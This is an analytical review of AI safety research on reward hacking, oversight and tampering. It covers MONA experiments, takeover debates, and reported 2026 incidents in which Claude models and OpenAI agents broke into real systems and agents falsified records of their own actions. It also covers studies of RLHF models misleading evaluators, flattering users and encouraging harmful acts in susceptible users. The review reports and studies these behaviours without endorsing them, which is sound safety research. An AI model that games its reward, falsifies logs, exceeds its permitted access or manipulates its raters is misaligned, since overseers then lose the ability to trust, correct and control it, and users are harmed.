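In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, solve short programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote ten tests that a correct program should pass, then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended on the share of these tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The model could therefore make the second step easier by writing weak tests in the first. This is a small-scale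 version of the enabling claim, since the model would be weakening the check on its own later work.

The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement they told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. Both methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the score for the program could reinforce the choice of tests.

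After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was hacking heavily. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it mostly wrote programs that returned a constant. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on the separate tests, even though it had also tried the hacking strategies during training.

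In the second step, a model trained with MONA could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, because this trick needs no preparation.

In the grid with the blocked camera, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. The grid was four tiles by four, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. As the horizon grew beyond MONA's single step, the agent became more likely to block the camera and push in both blocks.

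Adding random noise to the approval made the short-sighted agent less reliable at the task, and it needed a longer horizon to do well. But even with a lot of noise, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well and didn't hack. In a version where the agent needed two or three blocks to cover the camera, longer horizons were safe. A developer who doesn't know what the hack is, or how many steps it takes, would have to guess conservatively at a safe horizon.

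Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task, ten with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from their released data. The networks trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with a network that always hacked. Training it with MONA stopped the hacking in about as many steps as a new network took to learn the task.

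These neural-network results depend on perfect approval, which real overseers can't give. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers, one that predicted intended behaviour and one that predicted hacking. The best resulting agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak reassurance, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so longer training might restore its competence, bring back the hack, or both. The classifiers had also learned what hacking looked like, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because the overseer doesn't need to recognise a hack.

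### What the judge still faces

Suppose the bookkeeper's pay each month depends only on what the owner thinks of that month's work. If flattery in January makes the owner careless by June, the bookkeeper earns nothing extra for it in January, and June's pay does not reinforce what the bookkeeper did in January. Flattery about January's accounts still raises January's pay. MONA thus removes the incentive to corrupt a judge now for a later gain, but not the incentive to flatter the judge about the present action.

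The method therefore separates immediate effects from later ones, rather than effects on judges from effects on the world. An AI that could alter its own score in a single action might still have an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and too small to allow an unacceptably dangerous act. They admit that this could severely constrain a strongly superhuman system.

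The link between manipulation and later tampering becomes weaker but doesn't disappear. An AI trained this way has no incentive to manipulate its overseer in preparation for later tampering. But flattery that earns immediate reward may still damage the overseer's judgement as a side effect. If so, a later single-step hack would be more likely to get past the overseer, even though training never rewarded the flattery for making this possible.

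The flattery that remains needs a separate remedy. Developers could give the rater a helper AI that, for example, points out a key fact missing from a polished summary. Ward and colleagues use causal diagrams to show that this leaves the AI's incentive to deceive the rater in place. The AI's behaviour still affects the rating through the rater, and now also through the helper, so the AI has an incentive to deceive the helper as well. Reading the AI's internal workings has a similar drawback, because it gives the AI an incentive to disguise them. Both measures may still help by making deception harder.

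Ward and colleagues also discuss two ways of changing the objective. One penalizes an AI when people's preferences differ from what they would have been without it, which gives the AI an incentive to stop people from developing new interests. The other, a path-specific objective, ignores any benefit the AI gets by changing preferences. A video recommender would get credit for finding a film that a user already wants to see, but not for making the user want that sort of film. It would have no incentive to shape the user's taste, though it might do so by accident, and the method wouldn't prevent echo chambers.

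This could work for a recommender, but it's harder to apply to a human rater. A rating has to depend on what the rater thinks of an answer, so if training ignored every effect that passed through the rater's mind, there would be no feedback left. Designers would have to exclude the effects of manipulation and keep those of honest persuasion, and people disagree about where the boundary is.

### The price of short-sightedness

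A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinarily trained one, since it isn't trying to maximize total reward. Whether it does worse at the real task depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval the agent would find the best possible policy, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each point onwards. But a MONA agent would probably never find something like AlphaGo's 37th move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

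Overseers can get some of this performance back by basing their approval on better forecasts, but this makes the method somewhat less safe. The most cautious option is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be right, is to judge how useful the action would be if the AI carried on from there. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but traders in the programming experiment might correctly predict that weak tests would lead to a high score without mentioning that this would be cheating. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out the whole episode and bases approval on the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

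In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could still detect and patch most reward hacking, and should start by monitoring more closely. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be intolerable. They also warned that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because it selects for whatever the monitor misses.

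They imagine an AI that earns money online and discovers that it can send malicious code in phishing emails. If developers use ordinary training to penalize code that a scanner detects, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They argue that a MONA agent wouldn't learn this, since compressing the code wouldn't look any more useful to the overseer. That seems right if compressing and sending are separate steps. If one action does both and the scanner's penalty arrives immediately, disguising the code increases the reward for that step, and MONA offers no protection.

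A shorter horizon is also not guaranteed to always be safer. A series of actions that each look good to the overseer could add up to a multi-step hack by accident, although Farquhar and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. Reward can also change erratically with the horizon. In a small example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

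The more serious gap is goals that don't come from the reward. Developers' attempts to give a model a character, for instance, may lead it to pursue multi-step hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA did correct the network that began by always blocking the camera, but only because that network lost approval whenever it hacked. A model that took only approved actions during training, while waiting for a chance to do something else, would lose no approval, so training would not correct it.

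## The reply that an AI can tamper without fooling anyone

The necessity claim holds that tampering would fail if the AI hadn't manipulated its judges first. The simplest objection is that a model that behaves well in training while it waits for a chance to do something else may need only one chance. If it acts quickly and nobody can undo the result, alert overseers are little better off than misled ones, because both find out too late.

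Suppose the bookkeeper can empty the firm's account in an afternoon and leave the country. Even if the owner reads every statement carefully and discovers the theft the next morning, the money is gone. But if the bank holds large transfers for a week and sends the owner a notice, the bookkeeper needs the owner to ignore the notice, so months of flattery become useful again.

In the made-up example of twenty acts of tampering, misleading the overseer mattered so much because an alert overseer would have had twenty chances to notice the tampering. If the AI tampers only once, the overseer has only one chance, and even noticing may not help if the act is irreversible.

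### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires, among other things, that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people. If one tries, developers can keep retraining it, and its behaviour will change before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do damage that later training can't repair.

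He also gives a more formal version. Let $U_t(y)$ be the utility people can expect if the AI gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as intended from then on. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one choice of output can change this utility, and let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can train the AI on what it has just done. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is for the AI to fall short of a well-behaved system by a total of no more than roughly

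$$\rho k\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 1 and $k$ is 10, and ignore constant factors. After 10,000 decisions, the total shortfall is at most about 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million, it is at most about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. The AI keeps making mistakes, but the bound on the average shortfall shrinks. If a single decision can destroy everything people value, however, $\rho$ is as large as the total at stake, and the bound allows the AI to lose everything at the first decision.

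Mathematicians can prove bounds like this for simple learning systems but not for neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them. His argument also assumes that developers have a good way to score the AI's decisions. If flattery has corrupted their scores, retraining will reinforce the fault. The argument about corrupted judges is therefore strongest when the stakes are low, because correction then depends on people repeatedly recognising mistakes.

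Low stakes don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand the pieces, things could still go badly wrong, much as they do in his 2021 story.

The same kind of misbehaviour can be low-stakes or high-stakes. An AI that runs a power plant might falsify its meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any. People could discover this fairly easily and retrain the AI. If the AI escaped from its operators' control in a few actions, the failure would be high-stakes. If it escaped through a long series of small actions, people might still have time to notice and stop it. Developers can therefore make judgement more useful by slowing things down, as the bank does when it holds a transfer.

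### Taking over without thinking about people

Unlike the bookkeeper who empties the account, a very capable AI might not need to think about its overseers at all. Wentworth defends this more extreme view in the discussion of *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022).

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued there that an AI is much less likely to gain a huge amount of power if it isn't thinking about how to deceive its operators. People don't want it to take power, so they will try to notice any attempt. If they fail, the most obvious explanation is that the AI is preventing them from noticing. Shlegeris conceded that a powerful enough AI could take over without considering human resistance, just as people can build a house on an ant colony without considering how the ants will respond. But he thought this was substantially less likely than a takeover that relied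 on deception.

Wentworth agreed that this was the crux, and thought AI would become that much more powerful than people. The gap might not have to be very large. Wentworth imagined a policy dispute with a few dozen people who know little about how government works. They might organise a small protest, while Wentworth would find the one or two officials whose decision mattered and try to persuade them, perhaps without ever thinking about the protest. The protesters wouldn't know where the decision was being made, even though nobody had deceived them.

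Shlegeris suggested asking the AI every five minutes whether people would be happy with the outcome of its proposal. A capable AI would usually know, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate. Wentworth replied that nobody knows how to train an AI to answer such a question by consulting what it knows about the world. The AI might produce an answer that has little to do with its plans, and people might trust that answer, "thereby deceiving themselves". People also have to know which effects to ask about. The AI has no reason to hide an effect that they wouldn't notice and never ask about.

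Rohin Shah's answer to Wentworth is probably the best one. While an AI runs on computers that people oversee and can turn off, many of its easiest plans will fail because they reveal what it is doing. For example, it can't ask for far more resources than its task requires. If it avoids such plans because people would turn it off, it is already thinking about how to deceive them. It might instead have habits that keep such plans from ever occurring to it, but training must have given it those habits for some reason, and overseers might have noticed this during training. Shah was more sympathetic to Wentworth's view in the case of an AI loose on the internet, running on computers that nobody was watching.

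If Shah's answer is right, an AI is likely to deceive people while they can still switch it off, provided they are watching closely enough that its easiest plans would fail. If they aren't watching that closely, it can carry out those plans without hiding them.

### Force at the end

Carl Shulman made a related point in the comments on *What failure looks like*. Shulman thought the essay's wording had misled readers, including a journalist at Vox, into imagining a future in which AI merely makes people irrelevant. Shulman argued that by that stage any effective army would be automated, and people couldn't win a fight even if they were united. The story therefore ends with "AI controlling the means of coercive force", whatever came before.

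Christiano agreed that he had understated how bad the end would be. But he expected the failure to happen before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a war. He thought that by the time robot armies are killing people, the last chance to prevent it will have long passed. He also expected people to avoid the crudest failures for a long time. Most ways of corrupting sensors leave early hints, which a weaker AI could spot and penalize.

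Shulman's point counts against the idea that deception must continue to the end, but leaves open how the AI came to control the weapons.

### Four break-ins that no model tried to hide

In 2026, AI developers reported several cases in which models broke into real computer systems. These cases provide a small test of whether tampering requires deception, and which of the two tends to happen first.

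The AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and later found a fourth. All four occurred during tests of its Claude models' hacking ability. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Each was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

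Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs of the test, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public repository, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the test from various points in that episode, the model mostly continued the attack, so stopping may have been luck. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

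Anthropic found no attempt in any of the four cases to conceal evidence, evade oversight or coordinate with other AI agents. This finding doesn't cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model then took unauthorised actions online.

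The break-ins were fairly clearly world tampering, since the models entered or changed other people's systems in ways their overseers didn't want. They also went unnoticed. The fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Of the three organisations affected by the other incidents, Anthropic could initially reach two, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic's staff falsely believed that the tests were sealed off from the internet, but this was because of a misunderstanding with the contractor that built them, and no AI had misled them. The incidents are direct evidence against the necessity claim, even in its stronger form, that tampering can't stay undetected without deception.

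Claude Mythos 5's reasoning complicates this reply because it misled people after the incidents. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September, it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the model said it believed.

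Anthropic showed other copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the attack. Those copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly treated incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to admit the possibility, but hardly changed what it did. An unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet did stop it from publishing the software by its original route.

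Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, though the model admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27% of cases compared with 13%). Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards, and found that it would have missed this attack because it took the reasoning as evidence that the targets were simulated. A model can therefore mislead its overseers without hiding anything it did. In this case the risk came from reasoning that accompanied the tampering, and the model had made no earlier effort to win their trust.

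### The July incident at OpenAI

The order is harder to establish in the incident that prompted Anthropic's search. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased research model. It meant to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

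The accounts by METR and OpenAI give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving messages for one another on an internal software server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to that server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–6 July | The server fails, and OpenAI finds the intrusion and replaces the server |
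| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 9 July | Agents start falsifying parts of the records of their own actions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |

The agents took over an internal server before they falsified any records, as far as anyone knows, but they falsified records before they broke into Hugging Face. Whether intrusion or falsification came first therefore depends on which intrusion one counts. The agents of June and July were also different copies in different test runs, so the table doesn't show a single system moving from one kind of misbehaviour to another.

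The agents' reasons are more informative than the dates. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved the way the test required. They soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. So they tried to make the cheating look legitimate and looked for clues about how the scorer worked. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack when recruitment peaked, and 97 appeared to want the scorer's code, information about it or access to it. But OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that checked their records.

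Many of these agents tampered in the hope that it would help them fool a judge. This is the reverse of the enabling claim, which is that corrupting judges makes tampering easier. Since each could help the other, it is less likely that either always comes first.

METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of an action. All of these were small and fairly obvious tests. Agents also tried to alter entries they had already made, but METR saw no sign that any of them succeeded by 13 July, the end of the period under investigation.

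The agents showed much less interest in deceiving people. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a malicious submission to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description as typical of the worst attempts to deceive humans. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting people to what was going on, and none of them did.

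This partly supports Wentworth's view, because agents on computers that OpenAI controlled did a lot of damage with little apparent thought for the people in charge. But it doesn't show that they could have kept going if people had resisted. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and some of the remaining agents waited for it to come back. Shah had argued that plans which ignore the overseers will fail because the overseers notice, and these plans did fail, though only after the break-in.

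### How people found out

Defenders of the argument about corrupted judges can reply that people discovered these incidents because they could still tell that something was wrong. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security signals, flagged the intrusion. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July then led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, and Anthropic found its first three incidents the day after the search began. OpenAI and Anthropic both had largely accurate records to examine, and both changed their tests and monitoring afterwards. OpenAI also took the research model out of use.

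This is a good defence of the enabling claim. If the agents had managed to rewrite their records, or if Anthropic's only check had been the monitor that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning could persuade, people would have found less. The claim also allows for some tampering without deception. But the defence doesn't show that corrupting oversight always comes first, since several models tampered first or without trying to deceive anyone.

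It also gives the overseers too much credit, because nobody had to deceive OpenAI's staff for them to miss warnings. On 27 June, responders correctly connected the alert to agents that were sending messages through the server and using it to reach other systems, but the test went on. After the server failed in July, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

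Accurate records can make up for inattentive overseers, but only if somebody eventually reads them while there is still time to act. At Anthropic, nobody read the relevant transcripts closely enough when the incidents happened, but the transcripts were still available when someone had a reason to look. The first search still missed the January incident because it mistakenly left out a set of tests that also had internet access.

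In these cases there was still time to correct the problem, because the damage was serious but limited. OpenAI detected the activity eight days after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident. In Christiano's formula, these delays add to $k$, the number of decisions an AI makes before anyone can correct it. With delays that long, people could have corrected only failures that do their harm slowly. They would have discovered an irreversible act too late to prevent it, even though the model hadn't hidden anything.

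### The incidents nobody knows about

Known incidents are a biased sample. If an AI tampers with something and hides it successfully, the case won't appear in any company's report.

Suppose there have been 100 incidents, and the AI concealed its actions in half of them. If people discover 80% of the open cases but only 10% of the concealed ones, they will find 40 open cases and 5 concealed ones. Concealment will seem to occur in one incident in nine, when it occurs in half. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real discovery rates.

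METR acknowledges that its own investigation might have missed an agent that altered its records well enough to leave no trace in the transcripts. But METR saw a large gap between the crude tests in its data and tampering that could erase its own evidence, and it would have expected to find some attempts in between. This argument is reasonable when many agents are learning by trial and error, as these were, but it would be weaker for a model that could tamper well on its first attempt.

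The investigators also had to rely on AI to find the evidence. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. Other copies of the model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident it would have noticed a lie. If the model's readings were too charitable, the investigation may have understated how much the agents deceived people.

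These incidents may be atypical for other reasons too. They all happened in hacking tests, where developers had turned off some of the usual safeguards and told the models to attack something. Developers also keep unusually detailed records of such tests, so they can find misbehaviour that they might miss elsewhere.

Because of this bias, the sample can't show that most tampering happens openly or that deception rarely comes first. But even one well-documented break-in without deception still refutes the claim that tampering always requires it. METR (2026) rates agent incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and the other for how deceptive it was. Researchers can use such ratings to check whether the two are correlated in known incidents, but they are most likely to have missed the incidents that would score highest on both.

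## Does training on approval make human judges worse?

An AI can tamper without deceiving anyone, but misled overseers may catch less of what it does. Ordinary training would cause this only if teaching a model to win people's approval made their judgements less accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found a large effect, but other researchers have since found serious problems with how the study trained its models.

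### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. The oracle reward $R^*$ is what developers really want, which here means a correct answer. The human reward $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of a person with limited time. The training reward $R^{\text{train}}$ is the automatic score that replaces that person's verdict during training. If this score has the same weaknesses as human judgment, a model that learns to exploit it may fool people too.

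The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average). The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

For question answering, the researchers trained a task-specific reward model on people's assessments of similar arguments and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They had too little human data on programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable substitute because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators'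 verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. The first group had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct verdicts.

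| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training that restates the result. After training on the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

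The judges also rejected more right answers, so they hadn't simply become more credulous. In the task-specific case, errors rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If every new error had been the approval of a wrong answer, approval would have risen about as much as errors did, so roughly a third of the new errors must have been rejections of right answers.

Wen and colleagues checked some other explanations. A few gullible evaluators couldn't account for the result, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, did worse on the trained model's outputs. Reduced effort couldn't explain it either, because the students who evaluated programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Training as such wasn't the cause, because wrong outputs from models trained on correctness itself misled people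 much less often.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the models fooled them. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more plausible and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with few helper functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator's tests caught mistakes only in the untrained model's program.

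### A reward model that never saw the passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, began as an attempt to build on this study. When they reran the question-answering experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the average passage had about 5,000. They estimated that the shortened passage was too short to settle the question in 86–88% of cases.

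The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it had no way to reward an answer for being correct. Because the model being trained also usually couldn't work out the right answer, training could teach it little more than how to sound right.

Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

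This is strong evidence that the original setup was unusual, but it doesn't fully explain the original result. When the critics shortened the passages again while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the new instructions must have made some difference, even though the critics attribute the problem entirely to the missing text. They tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

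The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often shortens its inputs, and that they had withheld the passage deliberately, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The critics answered that the paper never mentions this. I find the reply partly convincing. Developers do reward work that nobody has checked properly, and the experiment shows what can happen when they do. But we can't infer much from the experiment about training in which the judge can see the relevant evidence.

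The human measurements are less affected. The evaluators did have the passage and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. How often normal training produces answers like these is now in doubt.

The programming result has held up better. The code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. This result also rests on just ten evaluators and was barely statistically significant ($p=0.049$).

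The critics question how much this experiment shows about whether training on approval leads models to mislead people, though they don't dispute that it gives models an incentive to do so.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Evaluators often lack information they need to judge an AI's work, and a reward model without the passage is an extreme case. A person rating an AI agent's work on a computer, for example, may see only a log or a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards in this situation.

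Let $G(\vec s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $\vec s$. The evaluator sees only some observations $\vec o$ and forms a belief $B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)$ about which events $\vec s'$ might have produced them. When each sequence of events always produces the same observations, the evaluator in effect values the work at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s')$$

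With unlimited ratings, RLHF favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, the one that looks best. Lang and colleagues prove that if this policy isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best, then the favoured policy has at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. One is deceptive inflation, where it makes people overestimate it more in order to look better. The other is overjustification, where it does worse work while making people underestimate it less. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole meeting with their adviser on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

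One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. To see how hiding errors could benefit the assistant, suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because it is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. On average, an honest attempt is then worth 2.5 to the user, and one that hides errors is worth 2.

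But suppose the user thinks a silent log means the assistant probably didn't try, and gives a hidden failure only a 10% chance. The silent log then seems worth −0.6, and hiding errors seems worth 4.7 on average. Training will favour hiding errors unless the user thinks there is at least a five-in-six chance that a silent log means a hidden failure. However, suspicion of silent logs can push an assistant to fill the log with details nobody wants.

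Developers can correct for this if they know what evaluators believe when they see each log. This correction led to the best policy in three of four simulated cases, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. Real evaluators' beliefs are much harder to know.

The evaluator in this theory can be wrong every time despite reasoning consistently from the available evidence. The theory can't show whether these errors change the evaluator, because it assumes a "stateless" human who reacts the same way to the same log however often the AI has fooled them.

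### When agreement beats accuracy

Even evaluators who see everything may prefer the wrong answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider a user who states a false belief, which a model can either endorse or contradict. They assume that training reaches the exact optimum of the standard RLHF objective. In that case the trained model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

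$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{b\,r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $r$ is the reward, and $b$ measures how hard training pushes for reward (it is the inverse of the penalty weight $\beta$ in the usual formula). Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Agreement with the false belief therefore becomes more common exactly when

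$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{b\,r}\mid\text{agree}\right]>\mathbb{E}\left[e^{b\,r}\mid\text{contradict}\right]$$

with both averages taken over the answers the original model would give. If training pushes only weakly, the condition is simply that agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than contradicting ones.

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers earn one point more than contradicting ones. Training with $b=1$ raises the rate of agreement to about 40%, and $b=3$ raises it to about 83%. A model that never agreed before training wouldn't change, because this kind of training only adjusts how often the model gives answers it could already give.

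The difference in reward comes from the people who compare answers. For each pair made up of an agreeing answer and a contradicting one, let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. Under the standard model of how preferences reflect rewards, agreement earns a higher average reward exactly when the average of

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

over such pairs is above zero.

Training can make agreement rarer even when raters prefer it most of the time. Suppose the original model has ten equally likely agreeing answers and one contradicting answer. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the contradiction with probability 60%, but the tenth with probability only 1%, perhaps because it endorses something dangerous. The log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to the contradiction then average about −0.09, so weak training makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger training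 largely removes the tenth answer and favours the other nine. At $b=1$, the average multiplier is 1.35 for agreeing answers and 1 for the contradiction, so agreement becomes more common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They took factual questions and added pressure from a user who was wrong. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that contradicted the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model agreed more often on those prompts and less often on the others, as the theory predicts.

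In this account, training amplifies raters' slight bias even if the raters themselves get no worse. The theory assumes unlimited ratings and perfect optimization, and the experiments used reward models rather than new human participants. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. That requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under strong pressure may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

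Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are a major cause, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, but chatbot companies do collect thumbs-up ratings from the same users who asked the questions.

### Learning whom to manipulate

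Training on users' ratings can also let a model adapt to individual users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small safety-tuned model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models.

In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model soon learned to give it. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the work, Carroll (2024) describes a user with a lottery addiction who was thinking of stealing money for tickets. The model told her she was only borrowing against her future winnings.

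Most real users would probably not reward this, so the researchers made only some users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character and to encourage only them. It gave the other 98% appropriate advice. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish this model from the original.

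Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up 75% of it, although the model's scores on safety tests improved. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings, but it backfired in one where the model had to book tickets and the booking tool failed. The model trained on unfiltered data learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained on filtered data stopped lying and learned to talk them out of booking. It told one user who wanted to attend an international film festival that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. Users would eventually have discovered the lie, but they might never have recognised the discouragement as manipulation.

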